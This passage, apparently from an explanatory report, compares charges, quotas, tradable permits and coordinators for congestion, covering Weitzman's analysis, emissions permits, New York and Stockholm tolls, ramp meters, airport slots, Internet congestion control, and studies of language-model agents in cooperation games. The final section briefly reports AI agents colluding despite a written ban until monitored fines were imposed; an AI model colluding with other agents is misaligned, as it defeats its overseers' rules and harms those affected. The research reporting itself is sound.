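- σ² is the variance of marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, around the planner's estimate.
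- C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises with output.
- B″ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes with output. It is negative because each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

Suppose marginal cost is equally likely to be 2 above or 2 below the estimate, so σ² = 4, and let C″ = 2. If marginal cost is 2 above the estimate, a firm facing a fixed price cuts output by 1 unit, which brings its marginal cost back to the price, while a firm ordered to produce a fixed quantity makes no cut. The best cut is between these two, at 2 / (C″ − B″).

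| | B″ = −1 | B″ = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut in output | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Cut under a price | 1 | 1 |
| Cut under an order | 0 | 0 |
| Loss under a price | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Loss under an order | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Advantage of the price | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The formula gives the same results: 4 · (−1 + 2) / 8 = 0.5 and 4 · (−3 + 2) / 8 = −0.5. If marginal cost turns out to be 2 lower than expected, the losses are the same, but the firm produces more instead of less.

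A price makes the firm adjust its output too much when its costs change, while an order prevents it from adjusting at all. The price does better if marginal cost rises faster with output than marginal benefit falls. More uncertainty about costs makes the difference larger but never reverses it.

Uncertainty about benefits does not affect the comparison if it is unrelated to costs, because neither a fixed price nor a fixed order responds to it. If costs tend to be high when benefits are high, a price makes the firm cut output when it is most valuable, which favours an order. The planner may also misjudge how strongly firms respond to prices. In the example with B″ = −1, the price loses all its advantage if the standard deviation of the firm's response is as large as the average response.

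Weitzman's formula treats marginal costs and benefits as straight lines near the planned output and assumes that errors shift the cost line without changing its slope. *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty* (1984) replaces these assumptions with curves estimated from data and errors proportional to cost, which it describes as more realistic.

### When a cap, slot or schedule is safer

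A hard limit is safer than a charge when harm rises steeply beyond a certain point. Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them probably costs more than necessary, since some airlines could spare aircraft more cheaply than others. But offering a price might attract too few aircraft, which would be a disaster. The doorway is similar, because one agent passes easily but two block each other. A charge for entering would have to be high enough to deter one agent but not both, and a small error in setting it could cause a deadlock or leave the door unused.

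Limits are also safer when agents respond strongly to small changes in price. If marginal cost in the example rose by only 0.5 per unit, an error of 2 would change output by 4 units under a fixed price. With B″ = −1, the formula then gives −4, a much larger disadvantage for prices than before. A firm with fixed capacity produces almost the same amount under either instrument, so the choice can rest on practical considerations.

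Schedules matter most when one agent's output is another's input. Weitzman gives the example of a large manufacturer that uses specialized ball bearings. If too few arrive, machines and materials stand idle at every later stage, and if too many arrive, the extras sit in storage. He notes that companies almost never run their own operations by setting internal prices and letting each division maximize profit. Ford and General Motors tried this on a small scale about a decade before he wrote, then went back to ordinary planning. This evidence for central control is only suggestive because, as Weitzman concedes, activities inside a firm may have unusually strong side effects on one another.

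Congestion on the two roads falls exactly between the cases that favour a price and those that favour a quantity. Suppose roadworks unexpectedly lengthen the first road from 1 hour to 1.2. The best share on the second road rises from 50% to 60%. A quota keeps it at 50%, while a fixed toll worth half an hour lets it rise to 70%. The social cost is 0.85 either way, and the minimum is 0.84. If the second road took x² hours instead of x, congestion would worsen faster and the quota would have the lower social cost, about 0.70 against 0.71 for the best fixed toll.

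The case for a price is stronger when production is split among several firms whose costs vary independently. With B″ = −3, the order had an advantage of 0.5 over the price for a single firm. If two similar firms share the production, the price has an advantage of 0.25, and with three firms this rises to 0.5. The price leads cheaper producers to make more and more expensive ones to make less, and the effects of their separate cost shocks partly cancel out in total output. If the same shock hits all the firms, such as a fuel shortage, the calculation is the same as for one firm.

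### Permits with a price ceiling and floor

Tradable permits fix only the total, so they work well if it doesn't matter who uses each permit. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed quotas may do better when the regulated goods are not close substitutes. For example, cleaning up one lake doesn't make up for polluting another, so trades between polluters on different lakes could leave one lake badly polluted.

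The authority can also adjust the total when the price moves too far. Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed such a system in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*. *Price-Responsive Allowance Supply in Emissions Markets* (Burtraw, Holt and colleagues, 2022) describes its three parts: the authority issues a set number of permits, sells more at a ceiling price, and pays firms a lower price for permits they leave unused.

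Suppose that when total emissions are E tons, one more ton does damage worth E and is expected to save firms 20 − E. The best total is then 10 tons, at a price of 10 per ton. But the saving could also turn out to be 14 − E or 26 − E. The table compares the resulting emissions.

| Saving from one more ton | Best total | Charge of 10 | Cap of 10 | Cap of 10, price floor 8, ceiling 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
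| 14 − E | 7 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 20 − E | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 26 − E | 13 | 16 | 10 | 14 |

In the last row, permits would trade at 16 under the plain cap, so firms buy extra permits at 12 until emissions reach 14. In the first row, permits would trade at 4, so firms use only 6 and collect 8 for each unused permit. The loss is the square of the difference between actual emissions and the best total. When the estimate is wrong, the loss is 9 under either the charge or the plain cap, but 1 under the combination.

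*A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading* (Stranlund, 2009) explains that the best combination of a charge and a cap can't do worse than the best charge or the best cap alone, because each is a special case of the combination. If every ton of emissions did the same damage, the combination would have no advantage over a charge alone, because a charge equal to that damage would always be right.

Stranlund also shows that adding a ceiling without a floor changes how many permits the authority should issue. The ceiling deals with unexpectedly high costs, so the cap applies only when costs are lower, and the authority can issue fewer permits. If the three rows are equally likely, issuing 8.5 permits with a ceiling of 13 gives an average loss of 1.5, the lowest of any such pair, compared with 6 for either the plain cap or the charge.

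More steps can bring the supply of permits still closer to the damage. In the example, an authority could offer the seventh permit at 7, the tenth at 10 and the thirteenth at 13, and the market would reach the best total in every row. In *Smart Cap*, Traeger and Karp also propose a cap that responds to the permit price, using the market to gather information that the regulator lacks. On the two roads, a toll that rises with traffic works similarly. When roadworks lengthen the first road, a toll of x on the second gives the best share, 60%, without anyone revising the toll.

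Roberts and Spence considered a version with many steps, each with its own type of permit, but each type might be traded by only a few firms. Burtraw and colleagues therefore propose selling a single type in an auction where the supply rises with the price. In their laboratory experiments, this design reduced swings in the permit price.

A permit supply that follows the damage also preserves part of any reduction that comes from outside the market. Suppose a city's energy-saving programme lowers the saving from an extra ton from 20 − E to 18 − E. Under a fixed cap of 10, the permit price falls to 8 and other firms use the permits, so total emissions don't change. Emissions fall to 9 if the supply follows the damage, and to 8 under a fixed charge of 10.

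Many existing emissions markets have price limits. Burtraw and colleagues consider steps towards a responsive supply an important reason for the success of two North American carbon markets, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative and the Western Climate Initiative. A price ceiling makes sense only if some excess is tolerable, so it would not suit two robots at a doorway that fits one, where entering together is unsafe at any price.

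### Information, communication and enforcement

Weitzman rejects the common argument that prices need less information than quantities, because a planner has to know where marginal cost meets marginal benefit to set either one correctly. The planner can send every producer the same price but must send each its own quota, which Weitzman considers only a minor advantage for prices. The difference between one message and many matters more when agents have to spread out. Ten identical users facing ten identical tolls can't work out from the tolls who should go where, whereas ten separate instructions can assign each user a place.

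| Fix | What the designer has to know | What it has to communicate | What it has to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge | Expected costs and harm | One price per resource | Payment for each use |
| Charge that varies with use | How harm grows with use, and current use | A changing price | Payment for each use |
| Direct assignment | Each agent's options and costs | An instruction to each agent | Obedience, even if switching would pay |
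| Tradable permits | The best total | The total and the trading rules | No use without a permit |
| Permits with price limits | The best total and how harm grows | The total, floor and ceiling | No use without a permit |

These requirements are for a good result, but a designer can often manage with less. For example, when travel times are linear, the best local tolls guarantee almost as good a result as tolls based on the whole network.

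Agents may not answer truthfully if a designer asks them for the missing information. Weitzman points out that firms have a reason to misstate their costs during planning, whether they expect a price or a quota. A charge also requires someone to measure use, which can be harder than checking whether a rule is followed. In his example of open-pit mines that pollute nearby water, measuring what seeps into the ground may be impossible, but an inspector can easily see whether a mine has installed the required equipment.

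Charges and quotas may need equally strong enforcement under normal conditions but different levels after an unexpected change. On the two roads, evading the half-hour toll or breaking the quota normally saves a driver the equivalent of half an hour. If roadworks lengthen the first road to 1.2 hours, evading the fixed toll still saves half an hour, but breaking the quota saves 0.7 hours. The quota then needs a larger penalty or more frequent checks.

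A penalty can also make an emissions cap work like a charge. If a firm can pay a fine instead of holding a permit, it will never pay more than the fine for a permit, so the fine acts as a price ceiling. Stranlund notes that some people see the penalties in the American sulphur dioxide market and the European carbon market this way, although both are so far above the permit price that regulators rarely apply them.

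## What have roads, airports and the Internet shown?

The field evidence on charges and coordinators comes from roads, airports and computer networks that adopted one or the other, including a few that later switched it off for a while. Nobody has randomly assigned the two fixes to otherwise identical places, so these cases can show what a fix did in one place, but not whether the other would have done better there.

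### New York's toll

Since 5 January 2025, drivers have paid a toll to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. Car drivers pay $9 once a day at peak times (5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays, 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. at weekends) and $2.25 overnight. Two highways along the rivers are free. The toll only approximates a marginal-cost toll, because a driver who parks after one block pays the same as one who circles all afternoon.

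The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) runs both the toll and most of the city's public transport. Its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) estimates that 11% fewer vehicles entered the area from January to October 2025 than would have without the toll. The figure includes vehicles on the free highways. It is approximate because the MTA estimated normal traffic from counts on a single October day in each of two earlier years, then adjusted for the season.

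Early-morning entries are clearer evidence that drivers respond to the price. On weekdays, entries rose only between 4 and 5 a.m. and fell most in the two hours after the peak price begins. Counts at ten-minute intervals show that private drivers shifted their entries to avoid the peak price, while trucks and taxis did not. A general decline in driving wouldn't produce that pattern.

Measures of speed disagree much more than counts of vehicles.

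| Source | What it measures | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | Road speeds in the zone, against an estimate without the toll | +11% |
| MTA | Speeds in the zone and on the free highways at peak toll hours, 2025 against 2024 | +4.6% |
| Transportation Research Board | Taxi and for-hire trips entirely inside the zone, 2025 against 2024 | about +1% |
| MTA | Morning speeds on bridges and tunnels into the zone, 2025 against 2024 | +23% |

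The first row comes from *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026), which used Google Maps data and estimated how fast New York's traffic would have moved without the toll from what happened in other large American cities. The gain in speed was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, as one would expect if some drivers came back once they noticed the roads were faster. The third row comes from a presentation by Adam Schmidt of the Citizens Budget Commission, a research group, in the Transportation Research Board's *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026). Average speeds on the trips in that row rose from 8.45 to 8.50 miles per hour.

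Comparing 2025 with 2024 understates the toll's effect if traffic would have slowed without the toll. That may explain part of the gap between the first two rows, but the figures also cover different roads and hours. The estimate by Cook and colleagues is the best guide to the toll's effect, provided that the other cities are a good comparison for New York.

Newer counts show no sign that traffic is returning. From March to mid-September 2026, weekday entries were 3.4% lower than a year earlier, according to SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026). But the city's indicator of yellow-taxi speeds fell to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in its open records. Speed also depends on how far each vehicle drives inside the zone and how much road space is open. SparkyData notes that the number of vehicles entering the area has fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, yet taxis slowed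 through the 2010s.

### Roads outside the zone

A toll on some roads can push traffic onto others. Before the toll's launch, most economists in one survey were unsure whether traffic just outside the tolled zone would increase. To test this, Cook and colleagues calculated the share of drivers on each stretch of road whose trips had also used streets in the zone. If the toll removes a tenth of trips to the zone, a road where half the drivers were on such trips should lose about a twentieth of its traffic.

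Speeds rose by 6.4% on roads where that share was at least 80%, and by 1% to 1.5% on highways and main roads where it was below 20%. Trips entirely outside the zone became 0.4% to 1.9% faster, depending on how close they were to it. The researchers found little evidence of offsetting slowdowns on any roads.

Jalopnik's *Manhattan's Congestion Pricing Also Slashed Drive Times In The Suburbs* reports the study's estimate that, in the period up to June 2025, drivers going into the congestion zone saved about 3 minutes a trip, or 83,000 hours a week in total. Other drivers saved an estimated 8 seconds a trip, but they made so many more trips that their total saving was at least 461,000 hours a week.

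In the earlier two-road example, the toll left no driver better off until drivers got the money back. New York's drivers seem to have gained as a group even without a refund, because most of them pay no toll and use roads that became faster. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), an earlier version of the study, estimates the gain at $14.3 million a week or more, before counting any benefit from the revenue.

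Some drivers probably diverted to the two free highways. On one of them, the FDR Drive, the MTA counted 10% more southbound vehicles in the busiest morning hour in April 2025 than in October 2024, though part of that could be seasonal. The trip along the monitored stretch took 2 seconds longer in that hour and 42 seconds longer between 5 and 6 p.m. The authorities had promised to act only if traffic rose by more than 5% and the delay reached two and a half minutes.

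Critics had also expected trucks avoiding the toll to pollute neighbourhoods along highways such as the Cross Bronx Expressway. Warren (2026), in *Congestion pricing hasn't changed much about NYC's air quality, city report finds*, reported that the city's health department found no increase in pollution there and little change in air quality anywhere. Cook and colleagues also found no detectable change in fine particles, spending in shops and restaurants, or foot traffic in the zone.

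*Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) found that ambulance response improved under congestion pricing, with little sign of displaced traffic nearby. The fire department had meanwhile told crews to take patients to the nearest hospital, so a standard before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effects of the two changes. The study therefore relied on differences at the zone's boundary.

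### Who pays in New York

The toll brought in $573 million by the end of October 2025, and running it cost $105 million, or 18% of the revenue, according to the MTA. Schmidt gives $578 million for the whole year, which must be the amount left after expenses. The money supports $15 billion of investment in public transport. Low-income drivers can get half off the peak toll after their first ten trips in a month.

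Private drivers pay a $9 toll once a day, while taxi passengers pay an extra $0.75 a trip and Uber or Lyft passengers an extra $1.50. A planning board arrived at these proportions by dividing a car's daily toll by the average number of trips a vehicle makes in the zone each day, which is 12 for a taxi and 6 for an app-based car. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025), in *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing*, object that a commuter makes only two trips a day, one in and one out, and so pays $4.50 for each. That is six times what a taxi passenger pays for a trip that may cause as much congestion.

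They also argue that the toll falls mainly on the wrong vehicles, since private cars make up only about a third of traffic inside the zone. This would explain why speeds rose much more on the bridges and tunnels, where private cars make up a larger share. Vehicle counts also fit their argument. SparkyData found that weekday entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7% between the spring and summer of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while entries by taxis and for-hire cars rose by 2%.

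The unfairness is smaller if one counts an older surcharge, which Ostrovsky and Yang set aside. Since 2019, passengers in Manhattan's busiest areas have paid another $2.50 in taxis and $2.75 in app-based cars. This brings the totals to $3.25 and $4.25 a trip, much closer to the commuter's $4.50. But taxis spend about half their time driving without a passenger, and no passenger pays for the congestion they cause then.

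A charge for time spent in the zone would more closely match the delay each vehicle causes. In the Transportation Research Board presentations, the analyst Charles Komanoff proposes replacing both surcharges with $0.15 a minute in taxis and $0.30 in app-based cars. His model predicts that this would raise the same revenue and increase the overall gain in speed from 4.3% to 6.4%. The 4.3% is far below Cook and colleagues' estimate of the current gain, so the comparison between the two charges is more useful than either figure.

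The toll also faced political opposition. New York authorised it in 2019, and the governor paused it in 2024 before reviving it at $9 instead of the planned $15. It will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031. Nessen (2026) reported in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* that the federal government tried to cancel the toll and lost in court, then in November 2026 offered $100 million to help other cities manage congestion, including by charging drivers.

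### Stockholm switches its charge off and on

Stockholm charged drivers for seven months in 2006, stopped for a year, and started again in August 2007. Drivers paid €1 to €2 each time they crossed a ring of 18 charging points around the inner city, up to €6 a day. Traffic across the ring fell by 22% during the trial and "almost rebounded" when it ended, according to TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*. Traffic fell again after the charge returned, and *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2014) puts the lasting reduction at around 20%.

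This is stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. A recession or a rise in fuel prices could explain the changes in traffic only if it started with the trial, ended with it and returned a year later. The sequence also shows that seven months of paying hadn't permanently changed how most people travelled.

The trial changed opinions more lastingly than it changed habits. Just before it began, 34% of residents said they would probably or very likely vote for a permanent charge, and 53% voted for one in the referendum after the trial ended.

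*The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) found that increases in the charges in Stockholm and Gothenburg reduced traffic less, for their size, than the original charges had. Perhaps the drivers with the easiest alternatives had already switched to them. The paper concludes that varying the charge between days or seasons would do little to change traffic. That would make it hard for a designer to correct a wrong forecast by adjusting the price.

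### Ramp meters in Minneapolis–St Paul

A similar test in Minnesota involved a coordinator, the ramp meter. This is a traffic light at a freeway entrance that lets in one or two cars at a time. It spreads out arrivals to keep the freeway below the point at which it jams, without charging drivers or telling them where to go. A jammed freeway carries fewer cars an hour than one that is almost full and still moving, so delaying cars at the entrance can increase the number that get through each hour.

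Drivers complained about the waits at the ramps, and the state legislature ordered a test. In October 2000 the state switched off all of the roughly 430 meters around Minneapolis and St Paul for eight weeks. Cambridge Systematics, a transport consultancy, compared traffic before and during the shutdown. Without the meters:

- the freeways carried 9% less traffic overall, and 14% less at the busiest times
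- freeway travel times rose by 22%
- crashes in peak periods rose by 26%, after adjusting for the season.

Waits at the ramps used up most of the time that drivers gained on the freeway, so the meters saved much less time overall than these figures suggest. The consultants estimated a net saving of about 25,000 hours a year, or only about 100 hours per working day for the entire region. The meters did more for safety and reliability. They prevented an estimated 1,000 crashes a year, and freeway travel times were almost twice as unpredictable without them.

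The drivers' complaint was therefore partly justified. The transport researchers David Levinson and Lei Zhang studied the same shutdown and found that meters helped long trips much more than short ones. Someone driving only a few exits waits as long at the ramp as a long-distance commuter but has less freeway to make up the time on. Unlike a toll, the wait raises no money that could compensate such drivers.

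The state switched the meters back on but used fewer of them, for shorter periods, and limited waits to four minutes at ordinary ramps and two minutes at ramps between freeways. The shutdown was too short to show how people would have adapted if the meters had stayed off, for example by moving closer to work.

### Airport slots and runway charges

An airport slot is permission to take off or land at a particular time. Without slots, an airline that adds a flight at a busy airport bears only part of the delay it causes. In 1969, the American government began limiting flights at five busy airports, including New York's LaGuardia.

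In April 2000, Congress loosened the limits on flights at LaGuardia for new airlines and for small jets serving smaller cities. Airlines asked to add more than 600 flights a day to an airport that was already close to full. By September, LaGuardia accounted for about a quarter of all flight delays in the country. The aviation regulator then capped the additional flights and distributed them by lottery from early 2001, and delays fell. The episode shows that the limits had been holding back more demand than the airport could handle. It provides little evidence about charges, because landing fees were based mainly on an aircraft's weight and didn't reflect the delay the aircraft caused.

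In 1968 the authority that runs New York's airports raised the minimum peak-hour runway fee for small aircraft from $5 to $25, and their peak-hour flights fell by about 30%. Boston's airport raised its fees for small aircraft in 1988, but the federal government struck down the new fees within months as unfair to operators of small aircraft. Both charges mostly affected private and commuter planes, so they don't show how large airlines would respond.

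The world's most crowded airports now normally use slots, which favour the airlines that already hold them. Under the usual international rules, an airline that uses a slot at least 80% of the time keeps it for the next season. Half of the unclaimed slots go first to new entrants, but few desirable ones become free, so an entrant may have to buy them. Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for one pair at Heathrow in 2016. The 80% rule can also lead airlines to fly nearly empty planes to keep their slots, which is why regulators suspended it during the pandemic.

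A runway charge would let an entrant pay to use a busy hour without finding an incumbent willing to sell. But a fair charge is hard to set. Suppose that an airline operates 60 of the 100 flights in a busy period and that another flight would delay each of the 100 by a minute. The airline would bear 60 of those 100 minutes itself, so a charge for the harm to others should cover only 40. A rival with 10 flights should pay for 90. This argument, which the economist Jan Brueckner made in 2002, implies that the correct charge would be lowest for the dominant airline.

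Airlines may not fully take into account the delays they cause to their own flights. Joseph Daniel found in 1995 that the dominant airline at Minneapolis–St Paul's airport didn't behave as though it did. If it gives up a busy time, smaller airlines may take it, so the dominant airline gains little by holding back. In that case, all airlines should pay closer to the full charge for the delays they cause. A slot limit avoids this dispute because the regulator needs to know only how many flights the runways can handle, but the regulator then has to decide who gets the slots.

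### Two answers to Internet congestion

In October 1986, the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Computers on the Internet send data in small packets, and a router that receives too many has to discard some. Senders at the time sent the missing packets again while continuing to send new ones. The repeats added to the congestion, so routers discarded even more packets, and the network was busy while delivering almost nothing.

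Van Jacobson, a researcher at one of the two sites, described a solution in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988). With his changes, a sender started with a small amount of data and sent more as acknowledgements came back. It treated a missing packet as a sign of congestion and cut the amount in transit, then increased it gradually, by about one packet per round trip.

Jacobson tested the changes on four pairs of machines sharing a slow link. Under the old rules, about 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were repeats, and one pair got less than a tenth of its fair share. Under the new rules, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the four pairs together used all of the link's capacity.

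This fix is closest to objective editing, because it changes what each sending program tries to do. In 1998 Frank Kelly and colleagues showed that senders of this kind can be modelled as weighing the value of a higher speed against a price that rises with congestion. A lost packet signals the price, but the sender doesn't pay it, so a program that ignores the signal does better than one that responds to it.

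Suppose ten ordinary senders share a link of 10 megabits per second with a program that always sends at 9. The ordinary senders slow down until they fit into the remaining 1 megabit per second, or about 0.1 each.

Fair queueing solves this problem by using the router as a coordinator. John Nagle proposed the idea in 1985, and Alan Demers, Srinivasan Keshav and Scott Shenker developed it in 1989. The router keeps a separate queue for each connection and serves the queues in turn. In the example, all eleven connections can then get about 0.9 megabits each. The program that sends at 9 megabits fills its own queue, and the router discards the excess without slowing the other connections. That program can still get more by opening several connections, unless the router groups them by user.

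Fair queueing protects each connection's share, but it can't stop an unresponsive sender, one that doesn't slow down when its data is lost, from wasting capacity. Suppose an unresponsive sender and an ordinary one share a 10-megabit link, and the unresponsive sender's data must then cross a second link that carries only 1 megabit. Fair queueing gives each sender 5 megabits on the first link, but 4 of the unresponsive sender's 5 are lost at the second. If it slowed down to 1, the ordinary sender could have 9. Sally Floyd and Kevin Fall used this kind of case in 1999 to argue that the Internet needs senders to limit their own rates even if its routers share capacity fairly.

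The Internet now uses both methods in different places. Nearly all web traffic relies on senders that adjust their own speed. Most operating systems use CUBIC, which makes the sender slow down after a packet is lost, while Google's BBR estimates the available capacity from delivery rates and delays. Fair queueing is most common near the edge of the network, where a few users share a slow connection. Large routers in the middle handle far more connections and usually have a single queue or a few queues for broad classes of traffic.

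FQ-CoDel, a widely used version of fair queueing, comes with many Linux systems and with the home-router software OpenWrt. It separates connections and also discards or marks packets when a queue lasts too long, which signals senders to slow down.

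## Do language-model agents respond better to instructions or to outside rules?

A language-model agent takes much of its objective from text, so a designer can change that objective by rewriting a few sentences, which is quicker than training and needs no system for collecting money. Instructions change how cooperative these agents are in social dilemmas, but the effect varies with the model and the wording, and it can disappear when the agent also has a conflicting goal. In one experiment, a written ban on collusion made little difference, while monitored fines prevented most of the severe cases.

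### Telling agents what to pursue

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three small language models to write strategies for three repeated games. Half of the requests called for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half called for a selfish one. The model that wrote each strategy then turned it into a program, and the programs played one another.

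- In the public-good game, players can contribute to a shared pool that doubles in value, as in the earlier mediator experiments.
- In the disaster game, each player can keep one unit or spend it on prevention. If at least half of the players spend it, everyone receives 2.
- In the shared-resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows, and each can take a normal share or twice as much.

The table shows how often the strategies cooperated, averaged over every possible history of the other players' moves in a short four-player game.

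| Model | Instruction | Public good | Disaster | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| | Selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| | Selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| | Selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |

The instruction changed behavior in the intended direction every time, but the resulting strategies differed between models. In the public-good game, Gemini's typical collective strategy cooperated only if all three other players had just cooperated. For Claude and GPT, one other cooperator was usually enough.

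Telling agents to care about the group can also make them cooperate too much. In the disaster game, any spending beyond the required half is wasted, and groups with only collective strategies overspent. The models did best when about half of the group had the collective instruction, although nobody had designed the instructions to divide the work.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that cooperate are responding to the stakes. Six copies of one model start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. If each player contributes a fair share of 20, all of them are sure to keep the other 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is more than 20 when p is below ½. The group therefore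 does best on average by contributing nothing when p is below ½ and exactly 120 when it is above ½.

Four of the five models paid roughly the fair share at every risk level above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and the money protected nothing. Removing words such as "must" and "disaster" from the prompt changed little. Telling each agent that only its own final payoff mattered had a much larger effect, as these average payments per agent show.

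| Model | Risk 0, neutral wording | Risk 0, goal stated | Risk 10%, goal stated | Risk 90%, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal stopped Claude and Gemini from paying when they had nothing to gain, but they still paid the full fair share at a risk of 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain the payments at 10%. A lack of understanding probably doesn't, because when the researchers separately asked the models under the original prompt which plan paid more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly at each risk level. Yet they paid about the same amount at every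 level, so a designer can't assume that a model will act on incentives just because it describes them correctly.

Details unrelated to goals can also affect the choice. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, gave seven models a single decision about how many tokens to take from a shared resource or contribute to a public good. The form was pre-filled with a number, which the model could change. In the resource game, pre-filling a number made the models more likely on average to choose it at all six values tested, including 30, which would ruin the resource if all four players chose it.

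The effect was weaker when the form included the words "select whatever number you prefer". The same model could follow the suggested number under one wording and almost ignore it under another. This makes it hard to certify that a model is cooperative without also keeping the text around each decision the same.

Some wording helps by stating a consequence. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation of agents sharing a resource, the designers told agents things like "If everyone fishes more than X, the lake will be empty". Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* that this improved cooperation. The sentence gives agents information rather than a new goal, and the designer has to know the right value of X.

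A developer can also train a model to cooperate instead of prompting it to. Tennant and colleagues (2025) rewarded a small language model for moral conduct in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that some of what it learned carried over to other simple games. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such training has the same weakness as prompting, because both rely on users or developers who are willing to make their own agents less selfish. They add that agents trained independently for their own payoffs in one-shot dilemmas tend to defect.

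### Do models that reason more cooperate less?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that early reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer, were worse at cooperating than conventional models. In their public-good game, seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the group.

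Agents also choose each round whether to join a group in which members can reward or punish one another. A punishment costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Each agent ends a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes, counting the 20 tokens available for rewards and punishments. The researchers told the agents the rules but not what to aim for.

| Model | Type | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average payoff per round |
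|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Conventional | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conventional | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conventional | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | Conventional | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 39.8 |

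Every reasoning model contributed less than every conventional one. But in the o3-mini rows, which compare the same model at different levels of effort, contributions rose with more reasoning. The gap between the two types may therefore come from other differences in how developers trained the models.

More reasoning still left o3-mini worse off. At high effort, its contributions should have produced a payoff of about 47.5 tokens, but it ended up with less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment probably caused the loss, since each punishment destroys 4 tokens in total. The high-effort agents punished almost as often as they rewarded, whereas three of the four conventional models hardly punished at all. When agents are left to enforce cooperation themselves, punishment can destroy more than the resulting cooperation adds.

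Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, found exceptions among reasoning models. They placed 225 agents in nine city blocks, each with room for 50. Agents are most satisfied when their block is half full, but they prefer a crowded block to an empty one. An agent in a block of 20 has a satisfaction of 0.80 and can raise it to 0.88 by moving to a block of 30. The move lowers the other agents' satisfaction by 1.36 in total, because it leaves one block emptier and the other more crowded.

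The reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 consistently favoured the group, even when this left them worse off. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini put themselves first by default but became more altruistic when the agents could post and "like" messages on a shared board. Li and colleagues asked all of the agents to consider both their own satisfaction and the group's, so their altruism may depend partly on that instruction.

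Results from newer models cast doubt on a simple link between reasoning and selfishness. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximize their own points in one-shot dilemmas. The five more recent models almost always defected, including two that weren't reasoning models. The sixth, GPT-4o from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most games. So agents with an explicitly selfish goal no longer need extended reasoning to defect.

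### When users copy whoever earns most

Relying on instructions is also harder if users can choose their own. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and either a collective or a selfish instruction. Users tended to copy the model and instruction of others who earned more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the results depended heavily on how many agents played in each game.

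| Game | Collective instructions, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective instructions, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare ranges from 0% (the worst possible total payoff) to 100% (the best). Willis and colleagues explain that some small groups consist entirely of cooperative agents and do so well that others copy them. If half of the users choose the collective instruction, one in 16 groups of 4 will be entirely cooperative by chance, but practically no group of 64 will be. A contributor to the public good also gets back half of each unit contributed in a group of 4, but only about 3% in a group of 64.

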